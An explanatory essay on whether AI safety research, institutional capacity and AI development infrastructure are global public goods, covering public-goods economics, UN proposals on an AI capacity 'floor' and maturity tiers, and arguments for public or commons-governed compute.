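# Institutional capacity and AI development infrastructure as global public goods

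## What a global public good is, and what is being claimed about AI

In economics, a public good is something that one party can use without leaving less of it for others, and that providers cannot practically stop anyone from using. Street lighting and national defence are examples. A global public good is one whose benefits reach people in most or all countries, such as a stable climate or the eradication of a disease. Economists expect markets to supply too little of any public good, and separate national governments to supply too little of a global one. Calling something a global public good therefore implies that countries should pay for it together, because otherwise there will not be enough of it.

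Since 2024, several groups of scientists, policy analysts and UN advisers have applied the term "global public good" to different things related to artificial intelligence (AI). Some mean the results of research on how to make AI systems safe. Others include institutional capacity, which is the staff, expertise, legal powers and procedures that public bodies use to assess, adopt and govern AI. They also include development infrastructure, meaning the computing power, data, models, tools, training, electricity and connectivity that people need to build or adapt AI systems. Sceptics answer that computing power is an ordinary private good, and that a rich country which pays for a poor country's computers is giving aid rather than providing a global public good. Much of this disagreement depends on definitions that economists developed long before anyone applied them to AI.

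### Four kinds of good

A good is rivalrous if one party's use leaves less for others. Bread is rivalrous, but a symphony is not, since any number of people can listen to it. A good is excludable if the provider can keep non-payers or outsiders from using it. Street lighting is not excludable, because a householder who pays for a streetlight cannot stop the neighbours from using its light. Paul Samuelson based his 1954 definition of public goods on non-rivalry, and Richard Musgrave added non-excludability in 1959, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods*. Classifying goods by both properties gives four kinds.

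| | Rivalrous | Not rivalrous |
|---|---|---|
| **Excludable** | Private good: a loaf of bread | Club good: a film in a cinema |
| **Not excludable** | Common-pool resource: fish in the open sea | Public good: street lighting |

A good's place in the table can change with technology and law. Radio broadcasts were a public good when anyone with a receiver could tune in, but they stopped being one when digital broadcasters could lock out non-subscribers. A toll road is a club good at night and closer to a private good at rush hour, when each extra car slows the others down. The classification also depends on whether one means an idea or an object built from it. The idea of a steam engine is a public good once it is known (patents aside), but any particular steam engine is a private good, because its owner can lock the shed and only one mill can use it at a time.

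Whether something is a public good doesn't depend on who pays for it. Official documents often call roads public goods because governments build them, but a toll gate can keep drivers off a road, and traffic can slow those already on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this usage to a confusion with positive externalities, which are benefits that reach people outside a transaction. For example, a beekeeper's bees pollinate the orchard next door whether or not the orchard's owner buys honey. Every public good has positive externalities, but so do many private goods, including roads, schools and power lines, which are the ones people most often mistake for public goods.

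### Why markets supply too little

Firms struggle to sell what people can get for free. The economist Tyler Cowen, in *Public Goods*, gives the example of a fireworks show. The show may be worth ten dollars to everyone in town, but everyone can watch from a window, so few will buy a ticket and the show may never happen. If the promoter can block the view for people without tickets, the show becomes a club good and the promoter can recover the cost. But this is also wasteful, because the ticket price turns away people who would have enjoyed the show without taking anything away from anyone else.

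How much of a public good ought there to be? With a private good, each buyer compares the price with the benefit to that buyer alone. With a public good everyone uses the same unit, so the benefits of that unit add up across all the users. Samuelson's condition follows from this: provide the good up to the point where the sum of everyone's marginal benefit (the value that each user puts on one more unit) equals the marginal cost of that unit. For *n* users,

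MB₁ + MB₂ + … + MBₙ = MC.

Suppose three countries could use a shared suite of tests for finding dangerous faults in AI systems. The suite costs $10 million to build, and each country values it at $4 million. Once it exists, all three can run it without wearing it out. Together they value it at $12 million, so it is worth building. But a country that builds it alone pays $10 million for something worth $4 million to it, so none of them builds it.

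The same arithmetic determines how large the suite should be. If an extra module costs 2 and is worth 1 to each of the three countries, its total value is 3 and it is worth adding, although no country would buy it alone. If the next module also costs 2 but is worth only 0.5 to each, its total value is 1.5, and the countries should not add it.

An obvious remedy is to split the bill. At a third each, every country pays 3.33 and comes out 0.67 ahead. The difficulty is that each would do better still by letting the others pay. Say that whichever countries sign up divide the full cost among themselves. A single country then faces these outcomes:

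| Other countries that pay | Result if it pays | Result if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 4 − 3.33 = 0.67 | 4 |
| One | 4 − 5 = −1 | 4 |
| None | 4 − 10 = −6 | 0 |

In every row, the country is better off not paying. All three countries can work this out, so none of them pays, and each gets 0 when it could have had 0.67. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party's best choice leads to a result that is worse for all of them.

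Free riding means enjoying a good that others pay for without contributing to it. Nobody in the example free rides, because no suite exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* distinguishes cases where the incentive to hold back stops production altogether from cases where a few contributors carry on and the rest take advantage.

The countries could agree that nobody builds anything unless all three pay. Each country then gains 0 by refusing and 0.67 by paying, so it does better to pay. This works because two countries would lose money by going ahead without the third. If each valued the suite at 6, two of them could build it for 5 each and still gain, so the third could reasonably refuse to pay and expect them to build it anyway.

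A second obstacle is that nobody can observe how much each country values the suite. If shares are based on declared values, a country that declares 2 instead of 4 pays 2, the other two pay 4 each, and the total still comes to 10. If two countries do this, the declared values add up to only 8 and the project fails. Governments have the same problem when they try to tax citizens according to how much each gains from a public good.

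Free riding also occurs with private goods. Treatment in a tax-funded health service is a private good by both tests, because the service treats one patient at a time and could turn away people who do not pay. People who evade the tax still ride free on those who pay it. Difficulty collecting contributions for something, such as an international fund for computing power, therefore does not show that it is a public good.

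### What "global" adds

Within a country, the standard answer to free riding is compulsion. John Stuart Mill argued in 1848 that no one would build lighthouses out of self-interest, because ships at sea cannot practically be made to pay a toll, and that the state should therefore build them and raise a levy. No authority can impose such a levy on countries. *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) makes the strong claim that neither markets nor governments have an effective mechanism for dealing with global public goods, because states are sovereign and any agreement binds only those that consent to it.

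Nordhaus also estimated the shortfall for climate policy. In a simplified model where countries differ only in size, a self-interested country counts only the damage its emissions do to itself, so it sets its carbon price at the worldwide damage per tonne multiplied by its share of world output. With ten equal countries, the global carbon price is 10 per cent of the efficient level. With economies of their actual sizes, it is about 12 per cent. Voluntary coalitions help little, because the only stable ones in this model have two or three members. Nordhaus found that a small tariff on imports from non-members could hold together a much larger coalition.

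The tariff works because market access is excludable, even though a stable climate is not. The economist Mancur Olson described a milder version in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the first book-length study of free riding, where a trade union offers cheap insurance to its members and people join to get it.

A group needs no levy or tariff if it is what Olson called "privileged", meaning that at least one member gains so much from the good that it will pay for the whole thing alone. If the largest country in the example valued the test suite at 11 instead of 4, it would build the suite for 10 and be 1 ahead, and the other two would get theirs free. The supply may still fall short of Samuelson's condition. If an extra module costs 2 and is worth 1.5 to the large country and 1 to each of the others, its total value of 3.5 makes it worth having, but the large country will not buy it.

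*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel et al., 2025) suggests that great powers might be in this position on AI safety. Such a state could set and enforce safety standards mainly for its own benefit and protect others in the process. The paper also warns that if several great powers each act alone, they may speed up the race between them and undo part of the good, a risk that Olson's arithmetic leaves out.

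### Sum, minimum and maximum

The supply of a global public good depends on whether countries contribute and on how their contributions combine. Economists call the formula for combining them an aggregation rule. They usually assumed that contributions add up. Jack Hirshleifer's *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983) added two other rules. Under the weakest-link rule, the group gets only as much as its smallest contributor provides, as when each member is responsible for one link of a chain. Under the best-shot rule, the group gets as much as its largest contributor provides, as when many laboratories look for a cure and one success is enough.

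Let three countries contribute 2, 3 and 7.

| Rule | Total supplied | If the country giving 2 gives 3 | If the country giving 7 gives 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 12 | 13 | 13 |
| Minimum (weakest link) | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Maximum (best shot) | 7 | 7 | 8 |

Under the sum rule, a donor's contribution has the same effect in any country. Under the minimum rule it helps only in the country that is furthest behind, and under the maximum rule only in the country that is furthest ahead. The best use of an AI budget could therefore be a ministry with no technical staff or the world's best-equipped laboratory, depending on which rule applies to the public good in question.

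The rules also change the incentive to free ride. Hirshleifer showed that undersupply tends to be milder than usual under the weakest-link rule and worse under the best-shot rule. Under the weakest-link rule, a country that gives less than its neighbours pulls the total down to its own level and suffers along with everyone else. Under the best-shot rule, any contribution below the largest is wasted, so each country has reason to wait and hope that another will contribute. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) had people play games under each of the rules, in which players moved in turn, and the results strongly confirmed the predictions.

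These findings concern willingness to pay, not ability to pay. A country that contributes 2 because it has only 2 cannot contribute 3, even if shown that it would benefit. If other countries want a higher minimum, they will have to pay for part of its contribution. An economist would therefore argue that helping poorly equipped countries is in the interest of well-equipped ones, but this argument depends on whether the weakest-link rule applies.

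Blomquist and colleagues think each of the rules applies to some part of AI safety. Shared standards for assessing AI systems need contributions from many parties. Basic monitoring, like disease surveillance, has to exist in every jurisdiction where people develop or deploy AI. A breakthrough in formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system behaves as specified, has to happen only once. They base these classifications on analogies with disease control and other fields, without measurements from AI.

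### What a ministry of health would need

An example helps distinguish "institutional capacity" from "development infrastructure". A hypothetical ministry of health in a country with few radiologists wants to use AI to look for tuberculosis in chest X-rays. It has found a suitable open-weight model, meaning one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. But the model was trained on images taken abroad, on newer machines and from patients with a different mix of illnesses. The ministry would like to continue the training on local images, check the result and use the model in district clinics.

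For the technical work, the ministry needs several thousand local X-rays with reliable diagnoses, time on specialised chips, software for training and testing, and engineers who know how to use these tools. The clinics need steady electricity and an internet connection that can transmit images. All of this is development infrastructure. The model itself is too, and it is the only item here that the ministry could download for free.

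The ministry could have every item and still fail. Somebody has to judge whether a model that misses one case in twelve is good enough for a clinic with no radiologist. Somebody needs the legal authority to release patients' images for training, or to refuse. If a company offers to adapt the model, an official has to write a contract that lets the ministry test the company's accuracy figures on the ministry's own patients. After the launch, a regulator has to collect reports of missed diagnoses and be able to order clinics to stop using the model. This is institutional capacity, and most of it consists of staff and legal powers, which a shipment of chips would not supply.

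If the ministry gives up, the result is what *Governing AI for Humanity*, the September 2024 report by the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI, calls a "missed use". The term covers benefits that people fail to take up or share because trust is lacking, or because of capacity gaps and ineffective governance. The Advisory Body's proposals include what a UN press release calls a "global AI capacity development network". The network's stated purpose is to strengthen the governance of AI, but it would offer training, computing resources and datasets to researchers and social entrepreneurs. The proposal therefore combines institutional capacity with AI development infrastructure, which the ministry's case keeps separate, and an argument for one can easily be mistaken for an argument for the other.

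### Four answers from 2024

In a March 2025 paper, Blomquist and colleagues connect this package to the economics by comparing four statements from 2024 and asking what each treats as the public good. Their account of the UN report is partly interpretation. The sentence they quote from it uses "global public good" for a joint investment in pooled scientific knowledge, and the extension to institutional capacity and development infrastructure is their own. They describe their aim as a research agenda and do not recommend particular policies.

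The Venice statement of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between leading Chinese and Western scientists, defines the public good as safety measures and methods of verifying them. The Manhattan Declaration, which 21 researchers and policy specialists signed in September 2024, defines it as scientific knowledge of what AI can do and what risks it carries. *AI Safety as Global Public Goods*, a Chinese report released in Shanghai in July 2024, defines it as the capability to govern AI, which countries can build by learning from one another's policies. The UN report counts technical safety, scientific knowledge, institutional capacity and development infrastructure as public goods.

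## The case for a minimum of AI capacity in every country

The broadest of the 2024 proposals came from the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024) begins with the difficulty of governing a technology that crosses borders, and proposes shared computers, datasets and training for countries that lack them. The body's members took part in a personal capacity and adopted the text by majority consensus, so no member is required to endorse every point.

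### From borders to a "floor"

AI companies draw on minerals and training data from many countries and deploy their systems across much of the world, but a national regulator's powers end at the border. The Advisory Body argues that a leading AI company often has more influence over how people use its systems than most governments acting alone, because the company can reduce risks at the source. An incident may also have causes in several jurisdictions, so that no single regulator sees them all.

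Rules that cover only some countries leave gaps. Governments might weaken protections to compete with one another, which the Advisory Body calls a "race to the bottom". A future ban on some dangerous use of AI would work only if countries everywhere accepted it and someone monitored compliance.

Most countries have had little part in writing such rules. The Advisory Body examined seven international AI initiatives from outside the UN and found that 118 countries were party to none of them. The seven were the AI principles of the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) and of the G20, the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention, ministerial statements by the Global Partnership on AI and the G7, and the declarations from the AI summits at Bletchley and Seoul.

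| UN regional group | Party to none of the seven | Countries in the group |
|---|---|---|
| Western European and Others | 0 | 29 |
| Eastern European | 1 | 23 |
| Latin American and Caribbean | 25 | 33 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 44 | 54 |
| African | 48 | 54 |
| All | 118 | 193 |

Only the seven members of the G7 were party to all the initiatives in the sample. No other country could have been, because the sample includes the G7's own statement. The count measures participation in talks, which depends on politics as well as expertise. Brazil, China and Ireland endorsed the Bletchley declaration but not the Seoul statement six months later, and a shortage of engineers is not a plausible explanation. Still, some of the initiatives are open to countries beyond the founders, and 118 countries had joined none of those in the sample.

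According to the Advisory Body, no developing country hosted any of the world's top 100 high-performance computing clusters, and only one African country appeared in the top 300. The Advisory Body acknowledges in a footnote that this is a proxy, since most such clusters lack the graphics processors that advanced AI needs. The ranking also excludes rented computing time, which is how most developers get access to chips. Renting is expensive, though. One company in the global South paid $70 million for a three-month training run.

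Computing power is one of three "enablers" in the argument, alongside talent and data. The Advisory Body holds that every society needs people who understand what AI can and cannot do, whether it buys, borrows or builds the technology, but that not every society needs computer scientists who can build models. Much of the world is missing from the data. About half of the leading health datasets come from a dozen organisations, ten in North America, one in Europe and one in Asia. All three enablers depend on electricity and internet access, without which a country cannot run a data centre or use one abroad.

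The Advisory Body concludes that many countries will not obtain basic AI capacity without international support, and that existing funds may not grow enough to provide that support. It therefore proposes pooling resources to "put a floor under the AI divide", the gap between countries that can build, adapt and govern AI and those that cannot. A floor would raise the worst-equipped countries to a basic level without necessarily closing their gap with the leading countries.

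The case rests partly on fairness and partly on common interest. On the second argument, richer countries would gain from a larger digital economy and from flows of talent and data, everyone would gain as good governance spread, and wider access would reduce the power of a handful of technology companies. The Advisory Body compares this with climate policy, where poorer countries need assistance before they can join the global effort.

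The comparison with carbon emissions fits institutional capacity better than development infrastructure. When a poor country avoids emitting a tonne of carbon, every other country benefits by the same amount. A regulator who spots a dangerous fault in a widely used AI system may also help people abroad. But a model that advises farmers in one local language, though it may be valuable to them, mostly helps those farmers. The premise that AI's effects cross borders therefore supports help with institutional capacity, but the case for helping with development infrastructure needs a further argument.

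The Advisory Body proposes shared computing facilities with built-in risk assessments and safety tests, which it calls a "governance stack". Developers who used the facilities would learn good practice, and small users would not have to validate everything themselves. On this argument, subsidised computing time helps spread safety practices, although a country could also adopt those practices without it.

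### What countries would share

The proposed Global Fund for AI, which the Advisory Body put at $350 million to $1 billion a year, was meant to bring three benefits. Countries in need would get access to the enablers. Working together on capacity would create "habits of cooperation" and soften geopolitical competition. Countries with different approaches to regulation would also have a reason to develop common templates for governing data, models and applications.

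Access mainly helps the recipients, while cooperation and common templates would help donors too. A template costs nothing extra when another country copies it, so it is closer to a public good in the economic sense than computing time is. The hope that joint training projects will reduce geopolitical rivalry is the weakest of the three arguments, because the Advisory Body offers no evidence for it and acknowledges that this rivalry already hinders scientific collaboration.

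It also states what the fund would not do. The fund would not guarantee compute "that even the wealthiest countries and companies struggle to acquire", and more compute may not always be the answer. The Advisory Body had smaller things in mind:

- enough shared compute to train small and medium-sized models, such as ones that serve farmers in their own language;
- a sandbox, or protected test environment, where developers could adapt existing open models with local data;
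- high-quality datasets in fields where no company has a commercial reason to build them;
- research on linking computers and models, and on new ways to assess AI systems.

Users would take turns using the machines and pay reasonable fees towards running costs. The hypothetical health ministry's tuberculosis project would fit this design well.

A capacity development network would provide much of this. The Advisory Body describes a chain of UN-affiliated centres, ideally with at least one or two in each region, that would make expertise, compute and training data available. Public officials would learn to govern AI. Researchers and social entrepreneurs would get trainers, datasets and protocols for using another centre's computers. University students and young researchers could take online courses, and promising individuals could take fellowships at universities or technology companies.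 Training would combine AI with other fields, such as public health, because systems that AI specialists design without knowing the field often fail in practice.

The network would follow the model of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, which pools money, talent and equipment from many states, but it would have no single central site. The Advisory Body called the idea a "distributed-CERN" and wanted it to stimulate national centres of excellence instead of concentrating hardware and talent. Different centres could lead on different tasks, with one hosting a computing cluster and another running training.

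Pooling computing capacity should bring some gain, because machines can lie idle and soon become outdated. A machine that one country uses for half the week could serve another country for the rest. But the Advisory Body also names obstacles: centres own different kinds of hardware, large jobs are hard to schedule, and urgent work such as weather forecasting has to keep its priority. Computing time also remains rivalrous when countries share it, because two large jobs cannot use the same chips at once.

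### Where the UN report uses the term "global public good"

*Governing AI for Humanity* uses the phrase "global public good" only twice, in the executive summary and in the matching passage of the main text. Both passages concern pooled scientific knowledge, and the recommendation that follows is for an international scientific panel. The Advisory Body presents the fund and the network elsewhere, under the heading "common benefits". Where "public good" appears without "global", it means the general welfare.

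The wider reading by Blomquist and colleagues, which adds institutional capacity and development infrastructure, still has some basis in the Advisory Body's argument. The Advisory Body claims that capacity in poorer countries benefits others, and it wants states to provide that capacity together. But many private goods also have positive externalities, and the plan to ration computing time and charge for it treats compute as rivalrous and excludable.

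In the comparison table in their 2025 paper, Blomquist and colleagues list basic AI capabilities that are "available to all" and development resources that are "openly accessible" as evidence that development infrastructure is non-excludable. These phrases describe a policy that providers might choose, but they leave open whether a provider could shut people out.

Because the Advisory Body reserved the term "global public good" for scientific knowledge, the case for a minimum of AI capacity in every country has to rest on need, fairness and any benefits to other countries, rather than on that label. This does not make the Advisory Body's proposals less worthwhile.

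### What experts thought was missing

The UN Secretary-General's technology office ran a survey for the Advisory Body from 9 to 21 August 2024. It invited over 1,000 people, and 121 replied, from 38 countries. Of these respondents, 46 per cent thought AI would probably make a major contribution to the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's development targets for 2030, within three years in high- and upper-middle-income countries. Only 21 per cent thought so for poorer countries, where about four in ten expected it to take at least ten years.

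Those who reported knowledge of poorer countries then rated 13 barriers to using AI for economic activity and the development goals, from 1 (not important) to 5 (very important). Between 69 and 72 people rated each barrier.

| Barrier in poorer countries | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| Poorer technological and communications infrastructure | 4.46 |
| Less access to compute | 4.44 |
| Less ability to train people to develop new models | 4.38 |
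| Less ability to keep people once trained | 4.37 |
| Less ability to train people to apply existing models | 4.30 |
| More difficulty collecting new data | 4.28 |
| Less access to existing datasets | 4.17 |
| Less access to existing models | 3.93 |
| Less ability to combine fragmented data | 3.91 |
| Lack of partnerships among domestic actors | 3.86 |
| Lack of partnerships with regional or international actors | 3.80 |
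| Lack of effective domestic policy to enable AI | 3.77 |
| Lack of international governance, interoperability and standards | 3.71 |

Respondents rated infrastructure and compute highest and institutions lowest. About 65 per cent called poor infrastructure "very important", against 34 per cent for the lack of international governance. Respondents still gave institutions weight, since even the lowest mean score was close to 4, or "important".

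If individual ratings varied by about one point, which is typical of such scales, a mean from 70 people is uncertain by roughly 0.23 either way. The difference between infrastructure and compute is then too small to be meaningful, but the gap of about 0.7 between compute and domestic policy is probably real among people like those who answered. It is less clear whether they represent experts in general, because the organisers drew the invitation list largely from UN networks and at most about 12 per cent of those invited replied.

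The survey's wording limits its findings on institutions more than its sample does. The survey asked what holds countries back from economic and development gains, not what they would need to prevent harm or protect people in other countries. The item on policy concerned policy "to enable AI", and no item covered officials who can test a product, write a contract or order a clinic to stop using a model. The low ranking of institutions is therefore a finding about barriers to growth, and is weak evidence of how much institutional capacity matters for safety.

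### The ability to govern as the shared good

Two months before the Advisory Body finished, the Shanghai report *AI Safety as Global Public Goods* started from the item that the survey's respondents would rank near the bottom. The report treats the capability to govern AI as the public good, and Blomquist and colleagues compare this capability with the shared frameworks for aviation and nuclear safety, through which countries learn from one another and coordinate. They also note that the report emphasizes balanced development as a condition for lasting governance. Two of them probably helped write the report, since its author list includes a K. Jia and a J. Zhao, and Kai Jia and Jing Zhao are among the co-authors of the 2025 paper.

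In the UN proposals, poorer countries mostly receive training and computing time. If policy lessons are the shared good, these countries can also contribute by trying out a rule and publishing the result, and the lesson from a failed rule may be as useful as the lesson from a successful one.

Aviation shows why a country's ability to govern might matter to other countries. According to the Advisory Body, common standards allow an aircraft that leaves New York to land in Geneva without a new safety audit. Both sides save money, but only because each has reason to trust the other's inspections. A country without competent inspectors cannot offer that assurance, even if it has adopted identical rules.

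The word "capability" covers both written procedures and the inspectors who apply them, which are different kinds of good. Any number of countries can copy a procedure for testing a medical AI system, but an inspector testing a system in Nairobi is not available in Lima that day. Blomquist and colleagues find strong public-good characteristics in best practices and incident-response protocols, but think that the expertise and institutional capacity needed to apply them "may be rivalrous and temporarily excludable". The Shanghai position is therefore strongest for governance knowledge, and extending it to governance staff requires the additional claim that their work protects people in other countries.

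### Five tiers and a minimum

The Advisory Body did not specify how high the minimum should be. The Secretary-General gave a fuller answer in July 2025 in the United Nations report *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), which the General Assembly had requested. The report sorts countries into five tiers of "AI maturity".

| Tier | Typical position | Main steps to the next tier |
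|---|---|---|
| 0: AI nascent | No AI strategy, or no clear plan to carry it out; unreliable power and internet; little data or expertise | Build the minimum capacity; write a phased strategy; set up a national AI centre |
| 1: AI experimenters | Basic compute in universities or government; pilot projects in health, education and farming | Add compute; choose priority sectors; improve data governance |
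| 2: AI ready | Mid-sized compute, such as a national data centre; some start-ups; a strategy in operation | Expand compute and data; finance start-ups; put legal safeguards in place |
| 3: AI-enabled | Wide use in public services and business; stable power; a skilled workforce | Learn to train large models; invest in advanced hardware and frontier research |
| 4: AI developers | Large general-purpose models of their own; leading research; substantial domestic compute | None: already at the frontier |

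The tier descriptions have no numerical thresholds, so two analysts could place the same country in different tiers. The Secretary-General expects the two lowest tiers to consist mostly of least developed countries, landlocked developing countries and small island states.

To leave tier 0, a country needs what the United Nations report calls "minimum irreducible AI capacity". This consists of a basic level of skills, compute, data and models, together with a national AI strategy and international collaboration. Local developers can adapt existing models, which is cheaper than building them from scratch. The compute must be open to public and private users and come with secure storage, enough energy and a stable connection. In 2024, 59 per cent of UN member states and 84 per cent of the least developed countries had no national AI strategy.

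With this minimum, a country could test uses of AI in public services, build datasets that reflect local conditions, and give trained people a reason to stay. Its legislators and regulators would know enough to write sensible rules, and its diplomats could take a real part in negotiations on international standards. The last two benefits bear on the governance gap that the Advisory Body started from, while the others mainly help the country itself.

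The Secretary-General expects the minimum to be similar in size everywhere at first, although details will vary with population, income and needs. If that is right, the cost per person will be far higher in a small island state than in a country of 100 million people. Small states would then have good reason to share a regional centre, as the Advisory Body's network would allow, instead of each buying its own machines.

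Private investors are unlikely to pay for the minimum. In tiers 0 and 1, according to the United Nations report, digital infrastructure is weak and the "risk-adjusted" return on capital, meaning the return after allowing for the chance of failure, is often too low. A made-up example shows the effect. An investor puts 100 into a small data centre and gets back 120 if it finds customers and steady power, but only 40 if it does not. With a one-in-twenty chance of failure, the investor can expect

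0.95 × 120 + 0.05 × 40 = 116.

With a one-in-four chance, the figure is

0.75 × 120 + 0.25 × 40 = 100.

In the riskier country the centre would probably succeed, but the investor could expect no profit. Without investment, the power supply and the pool of customers stay as they are, so the risk does not fall.

The Secretary-General therefore suggests that countries in the lowest tiers begin with a little local compute and rent the rest through the cloud, funding both with domestic revenue, philanthropy or aid. Development banks and patient investors become more likely partners as countries move up. By tier 4, private shareholders and lenders can finance much of the growth.

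This market failure differs from that of the fireworks show because the data centre can charge every user. Investors stay away because few users can pay and the project may collapse, and a commercial bakery might avoid the same town for the same reasons. Their absence is good evidence that the poorest countries need help, but it does not make compute a public good. Spillovers might still justify a subsidy, for example if engineers learned their trade at the centre and then moved to a ministry.

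The United Nations report argues for global help because regional funds may miss some countries. In 2025, African governments resolved to set up a large AI fund for the continent. Even if it reached all 54 African countries, 48 vulnerable states in other regions might remain without support from any recently announced international, regional or philanthropic programme.

### Several routes to capacity

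By then the UN had begun to build the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence, the one thing the Advisory Body had called a global public good. The General Assembly created the panel in 2025, and its 40 experts come from every region and serve in a personal capacity (UN News, 2026). The panel assesses evidence and has no regulatory powers. According to the United Nations, all member states receive its assessments at the same time, whatever their level of technology.

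In its July 2026 report, the panel concluded that countries need investment in infrastructure, education, technical expertise and institutions to govern and deploy AI on their own terms, according to UN News. The Next Web (2026) also reported the panel's warning that poorer nations might be unable "to build, inspect, or audit" the systems on which they increasingly depend. Inspecting and auditing are tasks for institutions, and a country may need to do both even if it never builds a model.

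The panel returned to the subject in November 2026 with a brief on capacity-building. The UN Innovation Network's summary, *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, reports the panel's finding that building frontier models is only one route to AI capacity. Applications designed for specific tasks have already brought documented benefits in health and agriculture. Examples of capacity-building include national training programmes, shared computing, and language resources that local developers created.

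The panel also found that access to AI does not guarantee that a country benefits, partly because systems that work well in English may work badly in other languages. According to UNIN, figures for compute, models and people trained are incomplete measures. Whether a country can use AI for its own purposes also depends on expertise, relevant data, effective institutions and the ability to evaluate and govern AI systems. In this account, institutions and compute are both conditions for benefiting from AI at all, whereas the 2024 survey had placed institutions at the bottom.

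This does not quite fit the five tiers, which form a single ladder with the training of large models at the top. The Secretary-General acknowledged that a country's path depends on its resources and long-term vision, but the tiers still measure progress partly by how much compute a country has. A ministry of agriculture that buys a proven tool for identifying crop diseases needs very little compute, but it needs people who can check whether the tool recognises the diseases on local farms, and officials who can stop its use if it does not.

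## The case for AI infrastructure that is publicly owned or held in common

A ministry that buys a proven tool depends on the company that sells it, and may have no good alternative if the company raises its price or withdraws the tool. Some researchers and policy specialists conclude that governments or groups of users should own part of the AI infrastructure. Their claim is about who ought to own and control compute, so they do not have to show that it is a public good in the economist's sense.

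### Public by choice

The Public AI Network (2024), a group from universities, think tanks and campaign organisations, makes this case in its white paper *Public AI*. The paper compares AI with railways, electricity, libraries and broadcasting, which many societies chose to make available to everyone. Libraries show why that choice does not depend on whether economists class a good as public or private. A book on loan is unavailable to the next reader, and a librarian can refuse to lend it, so it is a private good by both tests. Towns lend books free anyway, because people decided that reading should not depend on income.

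The claim that compute ought to be public is likewise a political judgement, and a finding that compute is rivalrous and excludable would not refute it. Its supporters have to explain why everyone should have access, and why public ownership would work better than regulating private companies or giving people money to buy compute from them.

The white paper's wording blurs the two claims. The network first called one feature of public AI "Permanently Public", then renamed it "Permanent Public Goods" in October 2024. The earlier name was more accurate, because the network would let public AI services charge users the cost of running the service, which would make the services excludable.

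The argument starts from the small number of companies that develop leading AI systems. According to the Public AI Network, the cost of compute, data, legal compliance and specialist staff keeps newcomers out, while feedback from users helps the largest firms improve their models. The network expects these firms to repeat a pattern from social media, search and app stores, where companies kept prices low until customers could not easily leave, then charged more and let quality fall. Because so many businesses would rely on AI, a price rise or an outage could affect the whole economy.

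The network doubts that regulation is enough. Rules can stop a company from doing something, but they can't make it build what the public wants, and a company may leave a regulated market instead of complying.

The comparison with social media is imperfect. People stay on a social media platform largely because their friends are there, whereas a ministry can move from one language model to another if its software and data work with both. The network itself proposes standards that would make switching easier, and governments could adopt those without owning any AI infrastructure. The worry about dependence is stronger for compute, where a newcomer needs a great deal of money before it can compete.

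### Access, accountability and permanence

The Public AI Network defines public AI by three features.

**Public access** means that everyone can use essential AI capabilities free or at cost. The reasoning is that people need some tools to take part in public life, as they once needed an affordable postal service. In 1851 the United States began to charge a flat rate for letters across the continent, and the network credits this with a flourishing of national culture. Publishing a model's code does not give people access if they cannot afford to run the model or if it does not work in their language. The network therefore wants a "public option", a publicly backed service that competes with private ones. Private firms would lose customers if they charged much more or offered a worse service, so even people who never used the public option could benefit.

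**Public accountability** means that the public has ultimate control over a system, from planning to maintenance. A regulator usually knows less than the company it oversees and often acts after the harm has happened. If the public takes part in development, its objections can change a system before its release. For example, the developers might decide never to pass users' information to advertisers. The network's model is the BBC, which has a public-interest charter instead of a profit motive. The network also suggests citizens' assemblies, data cooperatives and oversight by a public regulator, but doesn't choose among them.

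**Permanence** means that the service stays public and has the money to continue. Firms and agencies will not build on a service that may disappear or change hands. Users of Twitter and Reddit put billions of hours into what looked like shared spaces, and the owners later restricted access to earn a return. Without public compute, builders of public models can only publish them for others to run, so hosting companies earn the revenue while the builders depend on grants. The network's remedies include state ownership, fees that cover costs, and donations that give the donor no control.

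These features are hard to achieve. When the network surveyed existing projects in 2024, it found public compute programmes in North America and public models such as SEA-LION, which a national programme in Singapore built for Southeast Asian languages. It found no public service that covered everything from chips to the finished product.

### Rules made by the users

Public ownership normally leaves decisions to a government or an agency. A second group of writers wants users to make the rules, drawing on studies of shared pastures and fisheries.

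In 1968 the ecologist Garrett Hardin argued that people will ruin any pasture they share. Suppose ten herders use one, and an extra cow earns its owner 10 but does 15 worth of damage to the grass. The herders share the damage equally, so the owner loses only 1.5 and comes out 8.5 ahead, while the group loses 5. Every herder has the same reason to add cows. Hardin's readers concluded that someone must either privatise the pasture or police it.

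The political scientist Elinor Ostrom showed in 1990 that this conclusion was too hasty. Hardin's pasture was open to anyone, but many real communities limit who may use a pasture, forest or irrigation system and how much each user may take. Some of these arrangements have lasted for centuries. Ostrom found eight principles that the long-lasting arrangements tended to share. The table applies them to an imaginary computing cluster that twenty universities own together.

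| Ostrom's principle | What it could mean for the cluster |
|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | A list of the members and of the machines they share |
| Rules that suit local conditions and match use to contribution | A university that uses more hours pays more |
| Users can change the rules | Researchers vote on how to divide time between large and small jobs |
| Monitors answer to the users | Every member can see who used how many hours |
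| Graduated sanctions | A warning for the first wasted booking, suspension for the fifth |
| Cheap, quick ways to settle disputes | A panel hears appeals within days |
| The state accepts the users' right to organise | The law lets the members form a cooperative |
| Nested organisation in larger systems | Each campus decides small requests, and a joint board decides large ones |

Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, uses these principles to classify AI projects. An AI resource counts as commons-governed if a defined community shares it under rules the community made itself, not rules dictated by a private owner or the state. The taxonomy pairs each of the eight principles with each of five layers: data, compute, models, energy, and "knowledge and evaluation", which covers benchmarks and shared software. Garrido-Merchán rates how far existing institutions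 have developed each of the 40 combinations, and describes the ratings as a map of the published evidence, not a measurement.

### Data, compute and models

When a government publishes a dataset, officials decide what goes into it and who may use it. In a data cooperative, members pool their data, vote on the rules and share the proceeds. In a data trust, a trustee has a legal duty to act in the contributors' interest. Contributors have more control over a trust if they can instruct the trustee than if they can only leave.

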